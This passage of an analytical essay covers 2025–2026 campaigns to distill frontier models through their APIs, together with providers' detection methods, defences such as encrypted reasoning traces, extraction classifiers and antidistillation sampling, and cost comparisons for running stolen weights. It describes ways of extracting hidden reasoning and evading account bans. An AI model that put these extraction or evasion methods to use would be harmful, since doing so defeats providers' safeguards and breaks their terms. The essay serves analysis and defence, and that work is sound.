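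These uses have limits. Anshumann and colleagues note that pre-trained models are usually well calibrated, but that later training to make them helpful assistants can damage their calibration. Reasoning also makes log-probabilities harder to interpret. A model has usually settled on an answer in its hidden reasoning before it writes the final label, so the label may get a probability of 99% even if another attempt would have reached a different conclusion. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain why log-probabilities are unavailable with reasoning on, but this could be one reason, apart from any concern about distillation.

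Withholding log-probabilities from the strongest models denies customers some information about the teacher. In the backdoor experiments, logits passed on a teacher's peculiarities more reliably than text did. But withholding them probably has little effect on a student's general ability, because the customer still has the text and the list of log-probabilities never covered the student's own answers. I think there is a reasonable case for returning log-probabilities on short outputs such as labels, even from the best models. Classification, the most common use, needs only a few tokens per request, while a distiller needs long answers, so this limit would preserve that use and remove most of the training signal.

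## The 2025–2026 API campaigns: volume, detection and disputed effect

API customers have to request every answer from the provider, so the provider's logs record any collection of training text. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published what they had found in their logs, and US agencies made similar accusations against Chinese AI companies. In the largest campaign, operators linked to Alibaba made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months, each consisting of a request and the model's response. A lack of text therefore doesn't seem to have limited these companies, but researchers disagree about how much the collected text improved their models.

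### What providers and agencies reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. Moonshot covered a wider range of agent tasks and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which resembles the text-only marking method that Hong and colleagues tested.

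The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* describes a memo to Congress in which OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models. In June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba.

Three more reports followed in September. The broadest is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. It was released on 8 September, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese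 government's knowledge.

Two days later, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted campaigns by seven labs based in China since February. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. The operators got Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 to write out their reasoning on coding and agent tasks, and Alibaba used the transcripts for supervised fine-tuning of its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models. Anthropic also described smaller campaigns by Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi.

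On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a July effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no evidence for the link. CyberScoop, which ran the article, asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply.

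| Published in 2026 | Source | Period | Volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 February | Anthropic | not stated | over 16 million exchanges, three companies |
| 8 September | NSA, CISA and FBI | since at least late 2024 | billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, six companies |
| 10 September | Anthropic | May to July 2026 | over 151 million exchanges, Alibaba alone |
| 30 September | OpenAI | July 2026 | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users in two days, 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July |

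DeepSeek trained the smaller models it distilled from R1 on about 800,000 samples. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are almost 190 times that number, and even DeepSeek's 150,000 are nearly a fifth of it. But an exchange can contain much less than a training sample. An agent might make 100 requests to fix one bug, and at that rate 151 million exchanges would come to only about 1.5 million finished tasks.

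According to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot also fed Claude conversations between their own models and users, then trained on Claude's responses. This gives the student model some of the benefit of on-policy training, because Claude responds to conversations that the student's own replies helped shape. The exchanges therefore contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of users.

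### Why the totals don't add up to one number

Adding these figures would count some exchanges twice and leave out others. Anthropic's June and September figures both concern Alibaba. Any requests from May in the June figure would also be in the September total, which starts in May. The agencies' figure goes back to 2024 and covers several providers, so it probably includes some of the activity that Anthropic reported in February.

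The reports also use different units. OpenAI counted prompts and users, Anthropic counted exchanges, and the agencies mostly counted tokens. Converting between them requires the average length of an exchange, which none of the reports gives. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, they would total about 1.5 trillion tokens. Much of that would be repetition, since an agent usually sends the model its whole history at every step.

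Assigning the traffic to a company is also difficult. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's campaign had relayed requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Testifying to the US Senate in April, Helen Toner (2026) was careful to describe the February total as interactions that Anthropic "judged" to be distillation attempts. Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses, account details and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says it is highly confident in them, but outsiders can't check the underlying records.

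The jump from 16 million to 151 million also doesn't show that distillation grew ninefold, because the February report doesn't state how long the campaigns it covers lasted, and Anthropic was improving its detection throughout the year.

### The joint advisory's dates

The agencies write that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the models they say it used include Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September.

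The list fits the original R1 even less well. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve listed models existed. Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out a month after R1. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the model the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" were available early enough.

DeepSeek kept updating both models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions and given the wrong end date. They may also have combined several collection periods in one list. Either way, the advisory is weak evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1.

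The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model. Using it doesn't require access to OpenAI's API, so it hardly belongs in a list of restricted capabilities that a company extracted. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic provides some support for this claim by mentioning one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, though it may not be the same case.

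### How much the campaigns contributed

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The scale does suggest that the companies valued the outputs they collected. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But the amount of text a company collected doesn't show how much that text improved its models.

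Anthropic makes the slightly weaker claim that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities from American models. It has an interest in this conclusion because it supports US limits on chip exports to China, and it argues that rapid Chinese progress makes those limits look ineffective only because people overlook distillation. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, also treats what it calls adversarial distillation, which covers unauthorised extraction for foreign adversaries, as a serious threat.

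Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, thinks distillation explains only part of Chinese progress. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to Anthropic's February report, he describes today's distillation as a kind of synthetic data. A developer that uses such data still needs a good base model, a working RL system and enough chips to train on it.

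Lambert also considers distillation much more common than the accusations imply. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes it as standard across the industry, and the use of closed APIs for it as a long-standing grey area. Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed models, Nvidia's recent Nemotron models draw heavily on Chinese open-weight models, and Elon Musk's xAI has distilled from OpenAI. If every company distills to some extent, distillation alone can't explain why one company's models are better than another's.

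R1 is the hardest case to attribute mainly to distillation, because DeepSeek reports that the model's long reasoning came from RL. DeepSeek could still have used outputs from American models elsewhere and left this out of its paper. But other researchers have since produced similar gains with RL, so an undisclosed teacher model isn't needed to explain the basic result. The agencies also argue that the widely quoted $5.6 million training cost is misleading because it excludes the cost of distilled data.

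The evidence for Alibaba is stronger, because Anthropic traces the transcripts to particular Qwen models, but nobody outside Alibaba knows how those models would have scored without the transcripts. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another US think tank, cautions that benchmarks cannot separate the causes of an improvement. A benchmark measures only the finished model. If a developer changes the base model, the RL problems and the fine-tuning text, and the new version scores 10 points higher than the last one, the score does not show whether Claude's text contributed one of those points or nine.

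To find out, the developer would have to train a second copy of the model without Claude's text and compare the two. Anthropic ran a related experiment on its own student model. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning traces scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. Exact traces also did better in OpenAI's experiment, at least with a large reasoning budget. These experiments show that the text can be valuable, but without the student's score before this training, it is impossible to tell how much of the 80.4% came from Claude.

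Most of the accusations also concern large models such as Kimi K2, not the small models compared here. A small model could benefit indirectly, since Alibaba has distilled its small Qwen models from its larger ones. None of the reports measures how much of Claude's ability remains after that second distillation.

### How providers recognise a campaign

A single request from a distiller can look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such prompts become suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at one narrow skill that would be useful for training.

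Links between accounts can also reveal a campaign. In DeepSeek's campaign, Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It used account details to trace accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and found details that matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The US agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions used far more than one person plausibly could.

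Providers can detect only some campaigns by volume per account. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which is about one every 100 seconds around the clock. In OpenAI's July case, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts over two days, an average of four each. A usage limit low enough to catch them would also catch most honest customers, so OpenAI had to recognise a pattern that the prompts shared.

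Detection doesn't necessarily stop the collection, because distillers respond by using resellers, replacing banned accounts and changing their prompts. Anthropic observed an average of 1.6 million exchanges a day from Alibaba over three months, and banning one group of accounts only moved the traffic to another. OpenAI traced the campaign against it back to the first week of July and fully disrupted it on July 28.

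### Defences and their measured effect

Providers have since put more effort into making each exchange less useful for distillation. They mainly protect the reasoning trace, which the model needs to continue a long task but the customer doesn't need to read. Anthropic's API returns the trace encrypted, and Anthropic says that on several recent models only the account that created it, or a linked account, can reuse it. Someone who loses an account can't simply continue with the same transcripts on a new one.

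According to 许, Anthropic also stops newer API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation on some models, and it runs a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits and, since 24 September, pay for blocked requests. OpenAI has taken similar steps. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes classifiers that check what OpenAI's models send to outside tools, and an API rule that discards protected reasoning if a customer changes an earlier message.

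Both companies report large effects:

| | Before | After | What the figure measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 100% | 1–10% | data that distillers harvest, relative to the earlier level |
| OpenAI | 54.0% | 0.2% | share of extraction attempts that succeed in internal tests |

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes the 90 to 99% reduction as early evidence. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying extracted reasoning tokens fell by 10 to 100 times, which is the same range. Anthropic can measure only the collection it knows about, so the true reduction is smaller if some distillers have found routes it doesn't monitor.

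Even a 99% reduction could leave enough text to train a student. In a campaign the size of Alibaba's, a 99% reduction applied evenly would leave about 1.5 million exchanges, and a 90% reduction would leave about 15 million. Both are more than the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used, though each exchange may be only one step of a task. Distillers can also keep buying final answers and summaries. In Anthropic's experiment, a student trained on summaries scored 8.6 points lower than one trained on full traces, so it would still have scored above 70% if the traces had been completely hidden.

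OpenAI compared success rates for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. At a success rate of 54%, collecting 800,000 traces takes about 1.5 million attempts. At 0.2%, it takes 400 million, which would be expensive and very hard to hide. But 日本時事新聞 describes the rates as averages over several in-house tests. An average can be close to zero even if one method works reliably, and a distiller needs only one. The tests also can't include methods nobody at OpenAI has thought of.

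Neither company has published how much its defences weaken a real distiller's student model. The effect may be smaller than the extraction figures suggest. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences look effective immediately after distillation but not after the student is trained further.

### False alarms and other costs

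Anthropic's classifier has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to 许. If that is the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks, its reliability depends on how common real attempts are. Let $b$ be the share of requests that are extraction attempts, $s$ the share of those attempts that the classifier catches, and $f$ the false-positive rate. The chance that a flagged request is a real attempt is

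$$P(\text{attempt} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose the classifier catches 95% of attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of other requests. If one request in 100 is an attempt, 91% of flags are correct, but that falls to 9% if only one in 10,000 is.

Blocking one request by mistake does limited harm, but closing an account after one flag would often punish an honest customer, so it is better to use evidence from many requests. If false alarms were independent, only about one in 6,500 honest accounts that made 100 requests would get three or more flags. They aren't fully independent, because an unusual but legitimate program may trigger the classifier every time it runs. This is a good reason for a person to review accounts before closing them.

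These measures also burden honest customers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that they may have to pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. Some developers have had to change their software to work with the new rules. O'Shei argues that customers need to see the reasoning they pay for, since it is often the earliest sign that an agent is going wrong. This objection seems serious, particularly for agents allowed to delete files or spend money.

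The provider loses revenue too. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of starting, and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The company acknowledges that doing nothing would be easier, and that distillers may switch to models with weaker protection if other providers don't follow. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that technology could help solve the problem, while OpenAI and Anthropic were also asking the US government to act.

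### Answers meant to spoil training

The US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers to make the text less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* describes a way to do this by changing how the teacher model chooses its tokens. The reasoning still mostly makes sense to a reader, but it contains occasional oddities that worsen the performance of a student model trained on it.

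*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) reports tests on two sets of maths problems. The tests compare ordinary and altered samples at the same teacher accuracy, because raising the sampling temperature would also produce worse training text by making the teacher less accurate. In a talk on the paper, the presenter said that with the teacher at 80% accuracy, students trained on ordinary samples reached 62% and students trained on altered samples reached about 45%.

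A loss of 17 points is large, but the method also affects honest customers. Altering everyone's answers makes the product a little worse for all of them. If the provider alters only suspicious accounts' answers, an honest customer who triggers a false alarm pays for bad text without being told, which is arguably worse than refusing the request. The agencies also write that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect and look for countermeasures, so some of the altered text would probably never reach a student model.

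### What remains visible after a theft

A thief who runs stolen weights on their own hardware doesn't need an account, a payment card or the developer's permission. The developer can't count the prompts, compare their structure or notice three months of questions about coding. It also can't screen the traffic with a classifier or alter the model's answers.

The developer is therefore most likely to detect the theft while someone is getting into its systems and copying the files. That gives it much less time than Anthropic had to detect Alibaba's campaign, though a frontier model's weights are large and an unusual transfer of that size might be noticed.

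A thief who runs stolen weights on their own hardware can query the model without anyone else seeing the requests, which is especially useful for on-policy distillation. In the Thinking Machines run, the teacher scored about 300,000 of the student's answers, all to maths problems. If an API offered such scores, requesting that many would resemble the repetitive, narrowly focused traffic that providers already look for.

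API customers have one advantage over a thief in that they can switch to a better teacher when the provider releases one. MiniMax switched to Anthropic's newest model within a day of its release. Stolen weights don't improve, so they may not be the best available teacher for long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

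## One training corpus priced twice: paid API and local inference

An API customer pays the provider for every token, while someone running stolen weights pays only for computing time. Running the model locally saves about $150,000 on a set of reasoning answers the size of DeepSeek's, a small sum for a company that trains language models, and tens of millions of dollars on a pre-training corpus. A text-only API doesn't sell scores for the student's own answers, so there is no API price to compare with the cost of computing them locally.

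| Work for the teacher | Tokens | API, $25 per million | Local |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write 800,000 reasoning answers | 6.4 billion | $160,000 | $6,600 |
| Score 300,000 student answers | 1.3 billion | not for sale | $550 |
| Write a pre-training corpus | 2 trillion | $50 million | $2.1 million |
| Score an existing corpus | 2 trillion | not for sale | $840,000 |

The local figures assume Nvidia H100 GPUs at $3 an hour and a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. That size is a guess, because developers don't publish the sizes of the leading proprietary models.

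### Where the prices come from

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The strongest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both cost $8 for input and $40 for output, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that can wait, and OpenAI's *Pricing* lists the same discount.

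GPU rental prices vary more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the H100 at $2.95 an hour in late November. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists it at $4.50 an hour on demand, or from $0.79 if Nebius can interrupt the work.

LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) has the best public speed figures, from tests of DeepSeek-V3 on machines with eight H100s each. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, one machine processed 50,302 input tokens per second and, in a partly simulated test, generated 17,373 output tokens per second. At $24 an hour for the machine, output costs $0.38 per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so a teacher that uses 100 billion should cost about 2.7 times as much, or $1.04 per million.

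For scoring, it is simpler to count operations. If $N_T$ is the number of parameters the teacher uses per token, $D$ the number of tokens, $F$ the GPU's rated speed and $u$ the share of that speed it achieves, then

$$\text{GPU-hours} = \frac{2\,N_T\,D}{3600\,u\,F}$$

An H100 is rated at about $10^{15}$ operations per second for 16-bit numbers. If $u$ is 40%, scoring costs $0.42 per million tokens. That utilization seems realistic, since the reading speed LMSYS measured is equivalent to 47% of the 16-bit rating. However, DeepSeek's model does much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles faster.

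DeepSeek's own accounts provide a check on the LMSYS speeds. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* reports that the company served 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens in one day for $87,072, at $2 per GPU-hour. More than half of the input was already cached. At the LMSYS speeds and the same GPU price, processing the uncached input and generating the output would have cost about $66,000, so the real service cost about 30% more than that estimate. At DeepSeek's list prices, the day's revenue would have been 6.5 times its costs.

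Other measurements show slower local inference. For a workload with eight input tokens to every output token, the LMSYS speeds imply about 5,200 tokens per second on each H100. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports at most 1,376 for that kind of workload. This falls to 74 when each user must receive 50 tokens per second, because the GPU can then work on fewer answers at once. Someone producing training data can accept slow answers, but a thief with less skill than the LMSYS engineers might still pay four times the local prices used here.

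### The price of 800,000 reasoning answers

DeepSeek trained its smaller R1 models on about 800,000 samples. At 8,000 tokens each, a set of that size would contain 6.4 billion tokens and cost $160,000 at $25 per million. Prompts averaging 200 tokens would add only $800 to the total.

A thief could generate the same amount of text in about 2,200 H100-hours, for $6,600. That is 24 times cheaper than using the API, but the saving is probably less than a year's pay for one experienced AI engineer, so stealing a frontier model to avoid the API bill would make little sense. Training a student with 8 billion parameters for one pass over the whole set takes about 215 H100-hours, or $650.

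A distiller who has to buy four answers for each one kept pays $640,000 for the same amount of usable text. Hidden reasoning is a worse problem. If the API shows only 1,000 of the 8,000 tokens it charges for in each answer, the distiller still pays $160,000 but gets only 0.8 billion tokens, without the reasoning traces that made R1's students good. Buying more answers doesn't help, because they lack the traces too.

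Agent tasks also cost more because each request repeats the earlier history, so the input can cost more than the output. If each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators contained 9,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, they would cost about $10.6 million in total at Opus 5 prices. If the API read all the input from its cache, at a tenth of the usual input price, the total would be about $4.5 million.

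### Scores for the student's own answers

In Thinking Machines Lab's on-policy run, the teacher scored about 1.3 billion tokens of student text. Scoring that many tokens with the 100-billion-parameter teacher assumed here takes about 180 H100-hours and costs $550.

Most of the cost of on-policy distillation comes from generating the student's answers and updating the student. At $3 per GPU-hour, the whole stage cost $5,400 for Qwen's 8-billion-parameter student, against about $54,000 for Qwen's comparison RL run. An API customer who has to use RL because the teacher's scores aren't available therefore pays about $48,000 more for a student that is somewhat worse, at least on maths and code.

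A customer could also have the teacher mark the student's answers, as Hong and colleagues did with 17,000 maths problems. If every answer is 8,000 tokens long, and the teacher writes 1,000 tokens of criteria for each problem and 500 for each mark, the teacher's own answers would cost $13,600 at Opus 5 prices. Writing the criteria and marking the student's answers would add about $15,700. This is also affordable, although hidden reasoning before each mark would raise the cost.

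Neither substitute supplies the teacher's probability for each token. Submitting every prefix of every student answer to the API would work around this, but it would cost about $13 million at $5 per million input tokens, even with only one sample per position. Caching could cut that by up to 90%, but the remaining cost would still be thousands of times what a thief pays for local inference.

Scores are unavailable because providers choose not to sell them. A provider that scored customers' text at its normal input price would charge $6,500 for the whole run.

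### Two trillion tokens of pre-training text

Google trained its 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on 2 trillion tokens. Generating that many tokens through a paid API at $25 per million would cost $50 million. A thief running the stolen model locally could generate them for about $2.1 million.

But a thief can also do what Google did and have the teacher score text that already exists. This takes

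$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 2 \times 10^{12} = 4 \times 10^{23}$$

operations, or about 280,000 H100-hours, and costs $840,000. Training the 2-billion-parameter student on the corpus costs about $50,000, so nearly all the money goes on running the teacher.

The thief pays 60 times less, mostly because of the API's price rather than access to probabilities. Generating text locally is 24 times cheaper than buying it through the API, and scoring existing text instead of generating new text saves a further factor of 2.5. However, the $50 million buys 2 trillion tokens generated by the teacher, while the $840,000 buys the teacher's predictions on existing web pages.

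### Why scoring costs less than writing

Scoring a token and generating one take roughly the same amount of arithmetic, but they differ in how often the GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory.

Suppose a GPU takes 30 milliseconds to fetch the weights and half a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one token, and can do both at once. To score an existing answer of 8,000 tokens, it processes all the positions together, so it fetches the weights once and the arithmetic takes 4 seconds. To write the same answer, it must finish each token before starting the next, so it fetches the weights 8,000 times. That takes 240 seconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for most of it.

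The remedy is to write many answers at once. If the GPU writes 60 answers side by side, each fetch serves 60 tokens, and the time per answer falls to 4 seconds, the same as for scoring. In practice writing stays slower, because the model also has to fetch the stored keys and values for all the earlier tokens. These are different for each answer, so the answers can't share them, and they take up memory, which limits how many answers the GPU can write at once. In the LMSYS tests, reading was 2.4 to 2.9 times as fast as writing. Both Anthropic and OpenAI charge five times as much for output as for input.

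### Storing the teacher's probabilities

The thief could compute the probabilities for the corpus once and save them. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, each position takes 256,000 bytes, so 2 trillion positions take 512 petabytes. Storing that much at Nebius's standard rate would cost $7 million a month, over eight times the cost of computing the probabilities.

There are much smaller formats:

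| Stored at each position | Bytes | Total | Rent per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 128,000 probabilities | 256,000 | 512 petabytes | $7.0 million |
| Final hidden state, 7,168 numbers | 14,336 | 29 petabytes | $390,000 |
| 256 likeliest tokens | 1,536 | 3.1 petabytes | $42,000 |
| 64 random draws | 192 | 0.4 petabytes | $5,300 |

Of the three smaller formats, only the hidden state loses nothing apart from rounding. In *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) describe how to save the teacher's last hidden state and multiply it by the output matrix during training to recover every logit, and they report that DeepSeek already does this. The multiplication takes under 1% of the arithmetic needed to run the 100-billion-parameter teacher again, and anyone with the weights has the output matrix it requires. The table uses the width of DeepSeek-V3's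 hidden state, and a wider model would need more space.

Storing only the most likely tokens takes less space but leaves out part of the distribution. Developers often rescale the kept probabilities to add up to one. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that this doesn't solve the problem, because the loss then depends only on the ratios between the kept tokens. If the student halves the probability of all 256 kept tokens, the loss stays the same, so it doesn't correct the drift. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher and a 1-billion-parameter student, the teacher gave 2.2% of its probability to tokens outside the top 256. The student trained on the rescaled list gave them 7.8%, and one trained on the full distribution gave them 4.7%. Adding ordinary next-token training reduces the drift about fourfold. Khanbayov and Kurban also found that the choice of teacher and student mattered more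 than this effect.

Random draws take the least space, and Anshumann and colleagues showed that they are unbiased. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (2026) puts 64 draws per position at 19.2 terabytes for 100 billion tokens, or 192 bytes per position.

Someone training a single student can avoid storage by running the teacher alongside it and discarding each distribution after use. Storage saves money when there are several students. Running the teacher separately for three students costs $2.5 million in total, while scoring the corpus once and keeping random draws for a few months costs less than $900,000. In Anshumann and colleagues' tests, training from saved draws was also 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as training with a live teacher of at most 8 billion parameters.

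The developer can sometimes avoid even the first scoring run by saving the teacher's logits while the teacher is being trained, when the model has to compute them anyway. *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models* (2024) tested this and found that logits from late in training made better targets than early ones. Someone who steals the weights after training has to pay for the scoring run.

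Storage is hardly an issue for the smaller jobs. Even the full distributions for the 800,000 reasoning answers would cost about $22,000 a month to store. On-policy training uses each score once, so it doesn't need to store the scores.

### Other prices, answer lengths and teachers

The table below changes one assumption at a time. A dash means that the change has no effect on that figure.

| Change | Reasoning answers, API | Reasoning answers, local | New pre-training text, API | Scoring existing text, local |
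| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $160,000 | $6,600 | $50 million | $0.84 million |
| $40 per million (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2) | $256,000 | – | $80 million | – |
| $20 per million (the same models in batches) | $128,000 | – | $40 million | – |
| $5 per million (GPT-6.2 Sol in batches) | $32,000 | – | $10 million | – |
| 32,000 tokens per answer | $640,000 | $27,000 | – | – |
| 500,000 tokens per answer | $10 million | $415,000 | – | – |
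| H100 at $4.50 an hour | – | $10,000 | – | $1.3 million |
| Half the speed (20% utilisation for scoring) | – | $13,000 | – | $1.7 million |
| Teacher using 1 trillion parameters per token | – | $66,000 | – | $8.4 million |

A thief may not save money on reasoning answers. If the teacher is ten times larger, generation runs at half the speed and the thief pays the higher rent, producing them locally costs about $200,000, more than the API charges. Providers run their models at enormous scale and are probably better at it than most thieves would be. Either sum is small for a company that trains its own models, so account bans and hidden traces, rather than money, limit an API customer collecting ordinary reasoning data.

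Longer answers could change that. OpenAI allowed its students up to about 520,000 tokens in its cybersecurity tests. Buying 800,000 attempts of 500,000 tokens each would cost $10 million, an expense many companies would notice. The local figure is too low, because generation slows down as the context grows. A distiller might not need so many examples of such long tasks, but running the model locally could save a lot of money on this kind of text.

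For pre-training, the cheapest API option is close in price to the most expensive local one. Generating two trillion tokens with GPT-6.2 Sol in batches would cost $10 million, and scoring existing text with a trillion-parameter teacher would cost $8.4 million. The claim that only local access is practical therefore holds if the customer wants the strongest models to write the whole corpus, but is weaker if the customer would accept a cheaper model. Interruptible machines would give the thief a price advantage again, since scoring is easy to stop and restart. At Nebius's lowest advertised rate, the basic scoring job would cost about $220,000.

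Newer chips make little difference to the cost per token at current rents. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that Nvidia's GB200 generates tokens 2.7 times as fast as the H100. The closely related B200 rents for 3.2 times as much as the H100 according to EconoTimes, and 1.9 times as much at Nebius, so the cost per token could be about 20% higher or 30% lower than on the H100.

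A realistic customer would never buy the $50 million corpus, since an open-weight teacher can do both scoring jobs. Scoring 2 trillion tokens of web text with a model like DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $310,000, less than the thief pays to run the larger stolen model. Scoring the student's answers would cost about $200.
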